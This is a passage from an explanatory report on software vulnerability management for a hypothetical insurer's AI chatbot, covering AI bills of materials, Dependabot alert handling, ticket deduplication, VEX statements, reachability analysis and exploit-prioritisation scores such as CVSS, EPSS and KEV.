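With a hosted model, Pellworth has no file to inspect, so it depends on what the provider discloses. CISA warns that online services change so often that sending a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both the provider and the customer.

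### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials extends an SBOM to cover models and data. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what it should contain. The list covers the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Several of its fields could help with matching:

| Field | Possible use |
|---|---|
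| Model identifier | looking up the model in a database by CPE name, package URL or commit hash |
| Model version and date | distinguishing releases, or recording that the version is unknown |
| Hash of the model file | checking whether somebody has replaced the file |
| Lineage | finding models that developers built from a flawed one |
| External services | finding systems that use a hosted model |

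The G7 document calls such an inventory "not sufficient" by itself and recommends connecting it to scanners and advisories, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. Connecting them is difficult at present because few advisories identify a model in a form a scanner can match.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much of this information is available for public models. They used a generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to make inventories for 97,940 models that people had downloaded more than 100 times. The generator also gives each inventory a score out of 100:

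| Part of the inventory | Points available | Average share earned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic details of the model | 20 | 82% |
| Model card (data, limits, intended use) | 30 | 20% |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68% |

These shares add up to about 57 points, and penalties for missing fields reduce the average to 54.3. The perfect result for required fields means little, since these are fields such as the inventory's format and serial number.

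The score understates how useful the inventories are for matching, because every one had a model name, a version and a package URL. They are less useful for judging a model, as only 39% listed its datasets. Erfan and colleagues mostly checked whether a field had content, not whether the content was correct, so an incorrect version number would still have counted as complete. Almost every inventory had a description, but only 211 had a meaningful one.

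Companies have trouble filling in these inventories too. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a large multinational software company, where automatic tools filled in 40% of the fields for other suppliers' models. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that copies what it can from systems such as MLflow and uses a language model to write other parts from unstructured documents. A language model could invent a plausible dataset or version, so Pellworth should copy identifiers and hashes directly from the files and have a person check the rest.

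Pellworth could start its chatbot's inventory with the model's dated name and provider, the plug-ins and the container image. A scanner may find no advisory that matches the model's name, but when somebody publishes a warning about the model, staff can search the inventory for systems that use it.

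## How tickets are opened, merged, updated and closed

Software usually decides whether a finding becomes a ticket, who gets the ticket and when it closes. A bad rule can leave a vulnerability unfixed even when it was matched correctly. Pellworth could detect a flaw on the first night and still run the vulnerable version a year later because a rule dismissed the alert or closed the ticket too early.

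### Alerts in Dependabot

Dependabot is GitHub's tool for finding and updating vulnerable packages. It runs on more than 30 million repositories, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Dependabot malware alerts now cover eight ecosystems* (2026). It opens an alert for each flaw it finds, and the alert works as a simple ticket because it has a state and can have an owner.

GitHub's *Dependabot alerts* lists two triggers for an alert: a new vulnerability in the GitHub Advisory Database, and a change to the packages in the code. Dependabot scans only the default branch, normally the main version of the code, and ignores vulnerability advisories that GitHub's staff have not reviewed. But since August 2026, unreviewed reports of malicious packages can trigger alerts in eight ecosystems if a company has turned on malware alerts. This is because a package that steals passwords could do a lot of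 harm before staff reviewed the report.

Each alert lists the affected file, the severity and the fixed version, if there is one. GitHub emails new alerts to people who can change the code and have chosen to watch it. When a company first turns Dependabot on, GitHub doesn't send an email for every flaw it finds, so someone at Pellworth would have to open the list of alerts to see the oldest problems.

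GitHub's *Dependabot alert assignees are now generally available* (2026) announced in March that anyone who can change the code can also assign alerts. An alert can be assigned to a person, a team or an AI agent, and an agent will try to write a fix. If the agent fails, it stays assigned until a person removes it, according to GitHub's *Viewing and updating Dependabot alerts*, so an assigned alert may have nobody working on it.

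Dependabot can also propose the fix in a pull request, a suggested change that developers can accept (merge) or reject. GitHub's *Dependabot security updates* explains that the pull request upgrades the package to the lowest version that contains the fix. For Pellworth's chatbot, that would have meant upgrading langchain-core from 1.2.3 to 1.2.5, even if a newer release existed.

Outside npm, Dependabot can't update an indirect dependency such as langchain-core if the package that requires it would also have to change. It reports an error on the alert, and a developer has to work out which packages to upgrade together.

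A separate feature, version updates, opens pull requests for new releases whether or not they fix a flaw. Unlike security updates, it now waits three days after a release by default, so that other people have time to discover a broken or compromised version, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

### Rules that dismiss or delay alerts

A company can write rules that handle alerts before anyone gets a notification. GitHub's *Customizing auto-triage rules to prioritize Dependabot alerts* lists the conditions a rule can use, including the package, severity, weakness class, CVE ID and whether a fix exists. A rule can permanently dismiss matching alerts, hide them until a fix exists, or open pull requests for them. If a company-wide rule conflicts with a repository's own rule, the company-wide rule applies.

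None of these conditions describes the server that runs the code, so a company-wide rule that dismissed every medium-severity alert would treat Pellworth's public chatbot and an internal test program the same way. Pellworth would do better to set such a rule only for the repositories where it makes sense.

GitHub also supplies ready-made rules, described in its *Dependabot auto-triage rules*. One dismisses alerts about low-impact flaws in npm packages that programmers use only during development. Another dismisses malware alerts that cover every version of a package, which helps if a company's internal package shares its name with a malicious public one. GitHub warns that this rule also dismisses correct alerts about packages that are malicious in every version. The rule is off by default, and a company without such a name clash has no reason to turn it on.

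People can also dismiss alerts, and since July 2025 they have been able to dismiss many at once across an organisation, according to GitHub's *Managing Dependabot alerts with batched updates is now generally available* (2025). GitHub suggests dismissing an alert if a company has scheduled extensive work to upgrade the package. That shortens the list, but "dismissed" then covers both flaws that don't matter and flaws awaiting a long repair. Pellworth could put the repair ticket's number in the dismissal comment, which GitHub keeps for audits.

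GitHub can also require a reviewer to approve a dismissal. In an example from GitHub's documentation for programmers, the reviewer refuses a request whose only explanation is "No bandwidth to fix this right now".

### From GitHub to an issue tracker

Many companies plan their work in an issue tracker such as Jira, where a security repair competes with everything else a team has to do. Platforms such as DefectDojo and Dependency-Track can collect findings and pass them to a tracker. Pellworth could also write a small connector of its own, because GitHub sends webhooks (automatic messages to other programs) about alerts and lets programs read the alerts through an API. The connector would work like this:

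1. It receives a message about a new or changed alert.
2. It looks up the advisory's aliases and searches the tracker for a ticket about the same flaw.
3. It updates that ticket or opens a new one.
4. It assigns the ticket to the team that runs the software and sets a due date based on the severity.
5. Every night, it reads the full list of alerts, in case it missed a message.

GitHub sends a message when an alert's owner changes, so the connector can change the ticket's owner too. This is useful because GitHub's organisation-wide security overview doesn't show who owns each alert.

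GitHub doesn't list a due date among the contents of an alert, so Pellworth's limits of two days for critical flaws and two weeks for high ones belong in the tracker. The limits should run from when the finding first appears. If they ran from the advisory's publication, adding a package with a year-old advisory would create a ticket that was already overdue.

### Eighty findings and one upgrade

To avoid duplicate tickets, the connector needs a key that is the same whenever it sees the same problem:

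```text
key = (asset, component, version, canonical vulnerability ID)

("claims-chatbot", "pkg:pypi/langchain-core", "1.2.3", "CVE-2025-68664")
```

The asset is the repository or server that contains the component. The canonical ID is the single identifier the tool uses for a flaw, whichever alias a feed supplies. The CVE ID is a good choice if the flaw has one.

Suppose Pellworth has 40 repositories that use langchain-core 1.2.3, and its scanner reads two feeds. One lists the December flaw under its CVE ID and the other under its GHSA identifier. Without the key, Pellworth could get 80 tickets for what may be a single piece of work:

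| How the tool counts | Result |
|---|---:|
| Each identifier in each repository | 80 findings |
| Each flaw in each repository | 40 findings |
| Each upgrade | 1 task |

Some flaws get a CVE ID only after another database has published them. The connector should therefore store every alias and search for all of them, or it will open a second ticket when the CVE ID arrives.

Feeds also copy each other. Help Net Security reported that when GitHub began importing malware reports from OpenSSF's public collection, it found that more than half of the new npm reports each month had come from GitHub itself. GitHub's importer now checks a label that records each report's origin and drops the ones that came from GitHub.

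If the key includes the version, it changes when a team upgrades from 1.2.3 to 1.2.4, even if both versions are vulnerable. The tool would then close the old finding, open a new one and restart the clock, although the flaw never went away. The date the flaw first appeared should therefore be stored under the asset, component and flaw, without the version.

Pellworth could also merge too many tickets, for example by using one task for all 40 repositories. Some may use the older 0.3 series of langchain-core, where the fix is in 0.3.81, and telling those teams to install 1.2.5 would force them into a much larger upgrade than they need. One repository may contain the public chatbot and another an experiment that nobody runs, so they shouldn't share a deadline. If somebody closes the task after 39 teams upgrade, the fortieth repository stays vulnerable without an open ticket.

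Merging tickets by package is even riskier. A single ticket called "langchain-core is vulnerable" could cover both the December 2025 flaw and the one GitHub reviewed in May 2026. Upgrading to 1.2.5 fixes only the first, and dismissing the ticket because the first doesn't apply would hide the second. GitHub used to create one alert per vulnerable package but now creates one per vulnerability.

Merging the work but keeping the findings separate is safer. Pellworth's tracker could link 40 findings, each with its own owner and state, to one upgrade task that closes only when all 40 have closed. Dependabot similarly offers grouped security updates, in which one pull request can update several vulnerable packages. However, one incompatible package in a group can hold up the fixes for the others.

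### When an advisory changes

A ticket needs more states than "open" and "closed". Pellworth could use "waiting for a fix" when there is nothing to install, and "awaiting check" when a team has made a repair but no scan has confirmed it. A closed ticket should also have a reason, such as "repaired", "not affected", "advisory withdrawn" or "risk accepted". A ticket closed as "risk accepted" also needs a review date.

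Changes to the advisory or the software should then move the ticket:

| Change | What the tool should do |
|---|---|
| The affected range now includes the installed version | open a ticket, or reopen the old one |
| The affected range no longer includes the installed version | close the ticket as "not affected" and keep the old range in its history |
| The publisher withdraws the record | check the aliases, and close the ticket if no valid record remains |
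| The supplier disputes the record | keep the ticket open and ask a person to read the objection |
| A fixed version appears | move the ticket from "waiting for a fix" to "open" and set a due date |
| The severity score rises | shorten the deadline |
| The severity score falls | ask a person before extending the deadline |
| A scan finds a fixed version on the server | close the ticket as "repaired" |
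| A scan returns no components at all | leave the ticket open and check the scan |

A tool that reads each advisory only once misses later changes to the record. It would still skip the Ray flaw after OSV's correction, and it would have kept the wrong package name that NVD first gave for langchain-core. Changes can also come late; OSV.dev last changed its record of the DB-GPT file-deletion flaw in October 2026, 19 months after publication.

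The opposite error is leaving a ticket open after its advisory has been withdrawn. Ankit Kumar Honey, an engineering manager at GitHub, described malware reports that appear on Monday and disappear by Wednesday because they were wrong. A tool that read the feed only on Monday would leave developers with an open ticket to remove a harmless package.

To prepare for bad imports, GitHub stores the exact source of every malware report it imports, and it can reverse a whole batch at once. If an import would create more reports than a set limit, it stops and GitHub's staff get a warning. Pellworth's connector could store the advisory's identifier and `modified` time in each ticket, so staff could find every ticket that came from a bad import.

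How often to read a feed depends on the deadlines. An edition of GitHub's *Dependabot alerts* describes hourly updates from the main database for companies that run GitHub on their own servers. A nightly update would be enough for Pellworth's two-week deadline but would use up a good part of the two days Pellworth allows for a critical flaw.

If a rule has dismissed an alert, Dependabot can automatically reopen it when GitHub changes certain details of the advisory or when the package moves from development to production use. But nobody can reopen an alert that GitHub has marked as fixed. If a fix is incomplete and a new alert appears, Pellworth's connector should link the new alert to the old ticket so that the team can see what it has already tried.

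### When an alert disappears

Dependabot closes an alert when a developer merges its security update. The default branch then contains the fix, but the chatbot may still be running the old version until somebody builds and installs the new one. Pellworth's ticket should therefore move to "awaiting check" at the merge and close only when a scan of the running software finds the fixed version.

Alerts can also disappear without a repair. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts will pause on inactive repositories* (2026) announced that from 8 December 2026, GitHub will turn off alerts for most repositories with no activity in the past year and archive their existing alerts. Adding new code turns the alerts back on. GitHub made the change because the number of alerts is growing quickly, but a repository can be inactive because its program works well. If nobody has changed Pellworth's old claims system since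 last autumn, its alerts may disappear while customers still use it. A connector that treated a missing alert as a repaired flaw would then close all of the system's tickets.

Pellworth can prevent this by turning alerts back on for every repository whose software is still in use. Its connector should also require positive evidence of a repair and treat a missing alert as a reason to check.

Under GitHub's *Upcoming cloud data retention policy for closed security alerts* (2026), alerts that had been closed for at least two years disappeared from the website and the API on 25 September 2026. GitHub keeps them in an archive, but Pellworth should store its own history if an auditor might ask why somebody dismissed an alert in 2023.

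GitHub pauses Dependabot's updates if one of Dependabot's pull requests has been open for more than 90 days and nobody has interacted with any of them in that time. A notice appears in the repository, and the updates resume when somebody interacts with one of the pull requests. A month without new pull requests may therefore mean that Dependabot has stopped proposing fixes, which is most likely to happen to the teams that are furthest behind.

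### Tickets that an upgrade cannot close

Dependabot's alerts work best when there is a fixed version to install, but there isn't always one yet. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) tracked flaws in Maven Java packages in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*. For 106 of the 593 flaws with complete dates (17.9%), the fixed version came out after NVD published the flaw. Users typically waited weeks or months, and fixes for severe flaws were not consistently released faster.

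A rule that hides alerts until a fix exists is risky because attackers can already read about the flaw. Pellworth can reasonably postpone the upgrade, but it needs a ticket for protecting the server in the meantime.

A ticket that only says "upgrade" gives the team nothing to do in these cases, so it should ask for something else:

| Situation | What the ticket should ask for | When it can close |
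|---|---|---|
| No fixed version yet | block access to the vulnerable function or turn it off; check for a fix on a set date | a scan finds the fixed version |
| Abandoned project | replace the package, or take over its maintenance | the package is gone, or the company's own fix passes a test |
| Flaw in a hosted model | report it to the provider; limit what the model can do; consider another model | a test of the current model and its limits succeeds |
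| Model behaviour flaw | save the failed examples; set an acceptable result; change the model, instructions or filters | a repeat of the test meets that result and a person approves it |

GitHub's older help page *Viewing and updating vulnerable dependencies in your repository* recommends switching to a similar package when no safe version exists. Switching may take minutes for a small library but months for a framework such as LangChain. If Pellworth keeps an abandoned package, it should record who accepted the risk, what protects the server and when to review the decision.

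The team shouldn't close a ticket just because the provider of a hosted model says it has fixed the problem. The team should first repeat the attack that worked before, using Pellworth's own instructions and filters. It should also test again if the provider changes the model, because the flaw could return without a new advisory.

One good answer is weak evidence that a behaviour flaw has been fixed, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the chatbot gave worse replies to customers who write in poor English, the ticket should contain a set of paired questions and the largest difference in quality that Pellworth will accept. The team can then run the set several times before and after a change. If the difference still exceeds the limit, somebody has to decide whether to keep the chatbot running.

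### How often developers accept the updates

Developers reject or ignore many of Dependabot's pull requests, but they often fix the flaw another way. Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Dependencies*, examined 4,195 security updates in 978 actively maintained JavaScript projects. Developers merged 57% of them and later reversed none. The updates covered 4,978 vulnerabilities, which ended as follows:

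| Outcome | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---:|
| Developers merged Dependabot's fix | 53% |
| Developers fixed the flaw by hand | 30% |
| Nobody fixed the flaw during the study | 16% |

A closed pull request is therefore poor evidence of whether the software is still vulnerable. Pellworth's connector would often be wrong if it treated every rejected update as an ignored flaw. In about 15% of the manual fixes, developers installed the exact version Dependabot had suggested even though a newer one existed, so the rejected pull request may still have helped.

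Developers merged about half of Dependabot's successful fixes within a day, but half of the manual fixes took at least a month and a half. About 18% of all the vulnerabilities remained a year after Dependabot reported them, and critical ones disappeared faster than mild ones.

Most developers who rejected an update gave no reason, but Mohayeji and colleagues found 213 cases with an explanation. In 68 of these, the obstacle was how the project was run, usually that the GitHub repository was only a copy of code managed elsewhere. Another 59 concerned compatibility, and 39 concerned how the project used the package, including cases where it didn't use the package at all. Pellworth could record such reasons in its tickets, since an unused package should be removed, while an update that breaks the code needs a developer's time.

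Mohayeji and colleagues first published part of the study in 2023, so the data are several years old. An earlier study, *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (2021), covered 15,243 pull requests from Dependabot's predecessor and found a somewhat higher merge rate, possibly because the predecessor could merge its own pull requests.

Newer merge rates from two groups of scientific software projects cover pull requests in general, not only security fixes. In the projects around Galaxy, a platform for scientific analysis, developers merged 69% of 790 Dependabot pull requests and 89% of pull requests from people, according to *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026). *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) reports merge rates for nf-core, a collection of scientific data pipelines,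 of 72% for Dependabot, 97% for people and 98% for Renovate, another update tool.

Renovate's result suggests that developers don't reject updates simply because a program wrote them. The nf-core projects may have configured Renovate more carefully or used it for easier updates. In both groups, the median time to merge a Dependabot pull request was less than 14 hours, but that figure leaves out requests that developers ignored or rejected.

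The results are less encouraging when studies measure the flaws themselves. *Managing Software Component Quality with Automation* examined 476,738 cases of vulnerable dependencies in JavaScript packages. At any given time, packages with Dependabot were 2.5 times as likely to resolve a remaining flaw, which the study translates into 60% faster repairs. Their median repair time was still 82 days. Mohayeji and colleagues found that developers fixed most flaws within two weeks, but their study selected mature, active projects and started counting when Dependabot proposed the fix. The larger study includes stale and inactive packages, so it probably better reflects open-source software as a whole.

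Hasan and colleagues compared Dependabot's two kinds of update. They measured the time from the release of a fixed Java package to its installation in other projects:

| Dependabot feature in use | Cases | Median delay | Longer than 90 days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None visible | 993 | 110.6 days | 53% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 47% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31% |

Version updates have a head start because they can propose a new release before anyone publishes the flaw it fixes. But teams that set them up may also be more careful, so the feature probably doesn't explain the whole difference. All three delays are probably underestimates. Hasan and colleagues could date an upgrade in only 1,677 of 44,450 cases where a project depended on a vulnerable package, and projects that never upgraded have no delay to measure.

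Most of the delay came before anyone proposed the upgrade. In the largest group of cases with a linked pull request or issue, the first pull request or issue appeared a median of 105 days after NVD published the flaw, and developers made the change the day it appeared. Hasan and colleagues read 171 pull requests and issues, and only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. Developers mostly fixed these flaws through routine maintenance, perhaps without knowing it.

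When a new advisory arrives, Pellworth's connector could also check whether a routine pull request already contains the fixed version. In a small group of 30 cases, such a request had been open for a median of 74 days before NVD published the flaw, and developers took another 45 days to merge it. They might have merged it sooner if it had included a link to the advisory and a due date.

The connector still shouldn't rely on pull requests to detect repairs. Hasan and colleagues found no linked pull request or issue for 42% of the upgrades, so Pellworth would have needed a new scan to know that it could close those tickets.

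## Deciding which tickets apply and which come first

When a ticket reaches Pellworth's chatbot team, a program has checked only that a package name and version match an advisory. The team must still find out whether the flaw can harm Pellworth's systems. If it can, the team must decide how soon to fix it and which other tickets can wait.

### Recording whether a flaw applies

A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement records whether a known flaw matters in a particular product, in a form that programs can read. According to *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025), its main fields identify the product and the vulnerability and give a status. There are four statuses:

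| Status | Meaning | What happens to the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | the flaw can't do harm in this product | close it and keep the reason |
| Affected | the flaw can do harm, and users need to act | set a due date |
| Fixed | this version of the product contains a fix | close it once a scan finds that version |
| Under investigation | nobody has finished checking | leave it open |

Suppliers usually write VEX statements for their customers, but a company can also write them about its own systems. The vLLM flaw CVE-2026-41523, for example, is exploitable only if the server runs in Python's optimised mode. If Pellworth's server doesn't use that mode, the team could write:

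```text
product:        claims analysis server, vllm 0.21.0
vulnerability:  CVE-2026-41523
status:         not affected
reason:         the server does not use Python's optimised mode,
                so the safety check still runs
```

This stops being true if somebody later turns on optimised mode to speed up the server. The ticket should name the setting, so that a change to it reopens the ticket.

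As Zhou and colleagues point out, VEX is a format for communicating a conclusion about a flaw, and somebody still has to reach that conclusion. VEX moves that work from the customer to the supplier. This can save a lot of effort if one supplier's analysis serves a thousand customers, but the customers then depend on the supplier's judgement. Anyscale, for instance, did not consider the Ray flaw a vulnerability.

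Pellworth also can't assume that its scanner will read the VEX statements it receives. Rosso and colleagues report that few tools automatically process VEX data embedded in SBOMs that use the common CycloneDX format. They couldn't find a real SBOM that contained VEX data, although large companies such as Cisco publish separate VEX documents.

### Can the program reach the vulnerable code?

The most common reason for "not affected" is that the program never runs the vulnerable part of a package. Reachability analysis is meant to detect this automatically. A tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which. The tool starts at the program's entry points, such as the function that receives a customer's message, and follows the calls into the installed packages. If no path leads to the vulnerable function, the tool labels the flaw "not reachable".

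The tool has to know which function is vulnerable. The Go vulnerability database lists function names in a structured field, but most advisories for other languages mention them only in prose, if at all. Developers of the main SBOM tools told Zhou and colleagues that extracting these names on a large scale is an unsolved problem.

Zhou and colleagues checked 113 alerts from 16 open-source projects by hand and found only nine real problems. The four Python projects had 28 alerts, of which four were real, all in a music organiser called beets. Removing alerts about functions that the projects never used cut the total from 113 to 42 without losing any of the nine. However, the sample was small and left out projects with 20 or more alerts.

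The same team automated the check for 12 Go projects, which cut 121 alerts to 31. Some of the 90 discarded alerts may have been valid.

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what such a filter can miss. Five people with security experience labelled 75 cases in which a project used a package with a known flaw, spending about half an hour on each. The project was affected in only 22 cases (29.3%). In 38 of the other 53, the project couldn't reach the vulnerable code.

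Shi and colleagues could test reachability tools only on the 30 Go cases, because only Go had reliable function names. Their percentages imply these counts:

| Tool | Cases reported | Really affected, out of 7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| OSV-Scanner, versions only | 29 | 7 |
| OSV-Scanner with reachability | 21 | 6 |
| govulncheck | 9 | 2 |

Reachability analysis therefore filtered out seven false alarms and one real problem. Govulncheck, the Go project's own tool, did worse partly because it has to build a project before analysing it, and it built only 19 of the 30.

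The reduction is much smaller than in Zhou and colleagues' Go projects. Shi and colleagues took their cases from pull requests in which developers had already responded to a flaw, so they may have started with fewer obviously irrelevant alerts. Pellworth's queue probably contains more such alerts.

Results also depend on the language and the tool. *SCARVA* (2026) reports that the tool VulTracer removed 94% of the false positives from npm's built-in scanner. But a reachable flaw can still be harmless. In an example from *SCARVA*, the database MongoDB contains a vulnerable copy of the compression library Brotli. MongoDB's code can reach Brotli, but the default settings never select it. A call graph doesn't include settings, so somebody has to check them separately.

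### Why Python is harder

Reachability analysis would be especially useful for Python, where vulnerable dependencies are common. *PyPitfall* (2025) found 4,655 packages on PyPI that require a dependency version with a known flaw and 141,044 that allow one. It did not test how many of these packages could reach the vulnerable code.

Python also makes that test unreliable, because programs often store a function or class in a variable and call it later. A tool that reads the code without running it may not be able to tell what the variable will contain. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, measured the consequences in two small programs. They asked Joern, a code analysis tool, which functions the programs could reach, and then ran the programs to see which functions were used:

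| Program | Labelled "not reachable" | Actually ran |
|---|---:|---:|
| asciinema, which records terminal sessions | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r, which finds a website's subdomains | 24 | 19 |

These error rates are probably higher than usual, because the researchers chose programs for which Joern's call graph disagreed with one drawn by hand. But the cause is common in Python. When a user types "rec" or "play", asciinema stores the matching class in a variable and calls it later. Joern missed that call and therefore everything the class goes on to call. Four missing links accounted for 50 of the 113 errors.

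Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also tried changing "not reachable" to "unknown" wherever the call graph looked incomplete. This corrected 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. But it corrected none of the five errors that mattered most, where a security scanner had found a possible flaw in code that Joern had wrongly marked as unreachable.

LangChain presents the same difficulty because developers pass it components that it calls later. A "not reachable" result for langchain-core would therefore be weak evidence that a ticket does not apply.

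A tool that follows only Python calls would also miss vulnerable functions in libraries written in other languages. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* followed calls from Python into the libraries that packages bundle, such as OpenSSL. It found 39 packages whose Python code could reach a vulnerable function in a bundled library. Together, these packages have more than 47 million downloads a month.

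Pellworth could use "not reachable" to move a ticket down the list but not to close it. The team could also record which functions run during its normal tests. If the vulnerable function runs, it is reachable, but if it doesn't, the tests may have missed it.

### Signals for deciding what comes first

Once Pellworth knows that a flaw applies, it can use several public signals to set a deadline. They answer different questions:

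| Signal | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | how easy an attack is and how much harm it could do | whether anybody is likely to attack |
| EPSS | the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | the harm, and the company's own exposure |
| KEV | whether CISA has confirmed attacks | attacks that CISA hasn't confirmed |
| LEV | the chance that attackers have already exploited the flaw | direct evidence of attacks |
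| SSVC | how soon an organisation should act | nothing by design, but people have to supply current answers |

CVSS is the easiest to misuse, because a severity score looks like a priority. *CVSS is dead to us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), by a maintainer of the data transfer tool curl, objects that a single score can't describe the danger in the countless environments where people use a library like curl.

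The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses machine learning to estimate the probability that the flaw behind each CVE ID will be exploited. FIRST, the organisation that also maintains CVSS, publishes new estimates every day, so a flaw can move up Pellworth's list overnight even if the software has not changed.

EPSS scores are often low before attacks become known. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue had ever scored above 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no score at all. EPSS can be accurate and still give low scores to flaws that attackers go on to exploit. If 1,000 flaws each have an accurate score of 0.05, attackers will exploit about 50 of them. But a company that waited for a score above 0.5 would not have acted on most of the KEV flaws before CISA listed them.

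The KEV catalogue has stronger evidence but covers few flaws. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports 1,513 entries, compared with 4,599 in VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities. A KEV entry is a good reason to act immediately, but waiting for one is risky, as the Ray attacks showed. An entry's date is when CISA listed the flaw, and attacks may have started much earlier.

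NIST proposed Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) in 2025 to estimate how many attacks such lists miss. It combines a flaw's past EPSS scores, one for each 30-day period since publication:

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a flaw has an EPSS score of 0.10 in each of six periods, the chance that nobody exploited it is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so its LEV is about 0.47. The formula treats the periods as independent and carries over any errors in EPSS. LEV is more useful for finding old flaws that a company has neglected than for judging new ones.

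SSVC, which CISA uses in its enrichment of CVE records, produces a decision instead of a score. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) lists the questions in the version for coordinators such as CISA. Three are the ones CISA answered for the Ray flaw, about exploitation, automation and control. The fourth is how important the affected system is to the organisation's work and the public's well-being. For a flaw that attackers can automate and that gives them total control, CISA's tree gives these results:

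| Evidence of exploitation | Low importance | Medium importance | High importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Track | Track | Attend |
| Proof of concept | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Active attacks | Attend | Act | Act |

"Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means also watching it closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than normal, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible. CISA publishes answers to the first three questions for many CVE records, but Pellworth has to judge the importance of its own systems.

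Some companies prefer to combine the signals into one number. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* presents a weighted sum of CVSS, EPSS and SSVC only as an aid, not as an objective measure of risk. Choosing the weights requires judgement, and staff may find it harder to question a total than the answers in a decision tree.

### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures help compare rules for choosing tickets. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit:

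coverage = exploited flaws selected ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws selected ÷ all flaws selected

Suppose Pellworth has 1,000 open tickets, and attackers will exploit 20 of the flaws in the next six months. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Rule | Tickets selected | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CVSS of 9.0 or higher | 200 | 8 | 40% | 4% |
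| In KEV, or EPSS of 0.1 or higher | 50 | 12 | 60% | 24% |

The rule based on KEV and EPSS finds more of the exploited flaws with a quarter of the work. The difference is greater if the team has time for only 50 tickets. A random 50 of the 200 critical tickets would include about two exploited flaws, compared with 12 under the rule.

Selecting all 1,000 tickets would give perfect coverage but only 2% efficiency. Neither measure is enough by itself to choose a rule. Pellworth also has to consider how much work it can do and how much harm an attack would do. In this example, the more efficient rule would leave 950 tickets for later, including eight for exploited flaws.

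### How the rules perform on real flaws

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared CVSS and EPSS with a fixed amount of work. They reconstructed the scores of each flaw 30 days after NVD published it, so that neither ranking benefited from later information. Each ranking could select 5% of the flaws. They then counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to the KEV catalogue in the following 180 days:

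| Flaws published | Total | Selected by each ranking | Later in KEV | Found with CVSS | Found with EPSS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 38,368 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 15,141 | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

For 2025, EPSS selected 40% of the flaws listed in KEV (its coverage), compared with 12.5% for CVSS. But only 0.83% of the flaws EPSS selected were listed (its efficiency), or about one in 120. Some of the others may also have been exploited, because KEV is incomplete.

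The 2026 result doesn't show which score is better. CVSS has only 101 possible values, so thousands of flaws can share one. The 2025 group had 3,743 flaws with a score of 9.8, and the CVSS ranking had room for only 1,678 of them. Martinuz and Ceravolo selected the ones that NVD had published first. Other ways of breaking the tie would have given a result anywhere from three to nine for 2025, still well below EPSS. For 2026 the range was one to five, so CVSS could have done better or worse than EPSS depending on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

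A company that sorts its tickets by CVSS score therefore needs a sensible way to order tickets with the same score. Among those, Pellworth could, for example, put tickets for software that strangers can reach ahead of the rest.

The results also depend on who supplied the scores, most of which came from organisations other than NIST. When Martinuz and Ceravolo ignored those scores, the CVSS ranking found only one of the listed flaws in 2025 and none in 2026. NIST now scores fewer records, so companies that rank by CVSS depend more on these other organisations.

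Both rankings missed 21 of the 40 listed flaws in 2025 and six of the 11 in 2026. The study also provides little evidence about the fastest attacks, because it left out flaws that CISA had listed within the first 30 days. In a second test, seven days after publication, EPSS found 23 of 60 listed flaws in the 2025 group and CVSS found 14. But of the 22 that CISA listed between day 8 and day 30, each ranking found ten. Since 15 June 2026, FIRST has used a new version of EPSS, which could perform differently.

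Other comparisons give very different figures. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) measured an efficiency of 0.5% for CVSS, 4.9% for EPSS and 74.3% for KEV, with KEV covering 86.7% of the exploited flaws. The earlier EPSS research it cites found 3.9% for CVSS and 45.5% for EPSS. The studies used different flaws and evidence of attacks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but EPSS was roughly ten times as efficient as CVSS in both.

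*Vulnerability Management Chaining* compared KEV, a list of known exploited flaws, with suppliers' reports of exploitation. The two should largely agree, so KEV's high figures are unsurprising and don't establish that it would have warned a company before the attacks.

### Langflow: one flaw, signal by signal

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI applications by connecting components on a screen. In versions before 1.3.0, a flaw (CVE-2025-3248) let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run Python code on it without logging in.

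| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | researchers at Horizon3.ai reported the flaw |
| Late March 2025 | Langflow released the fix in version 1.3.0 |
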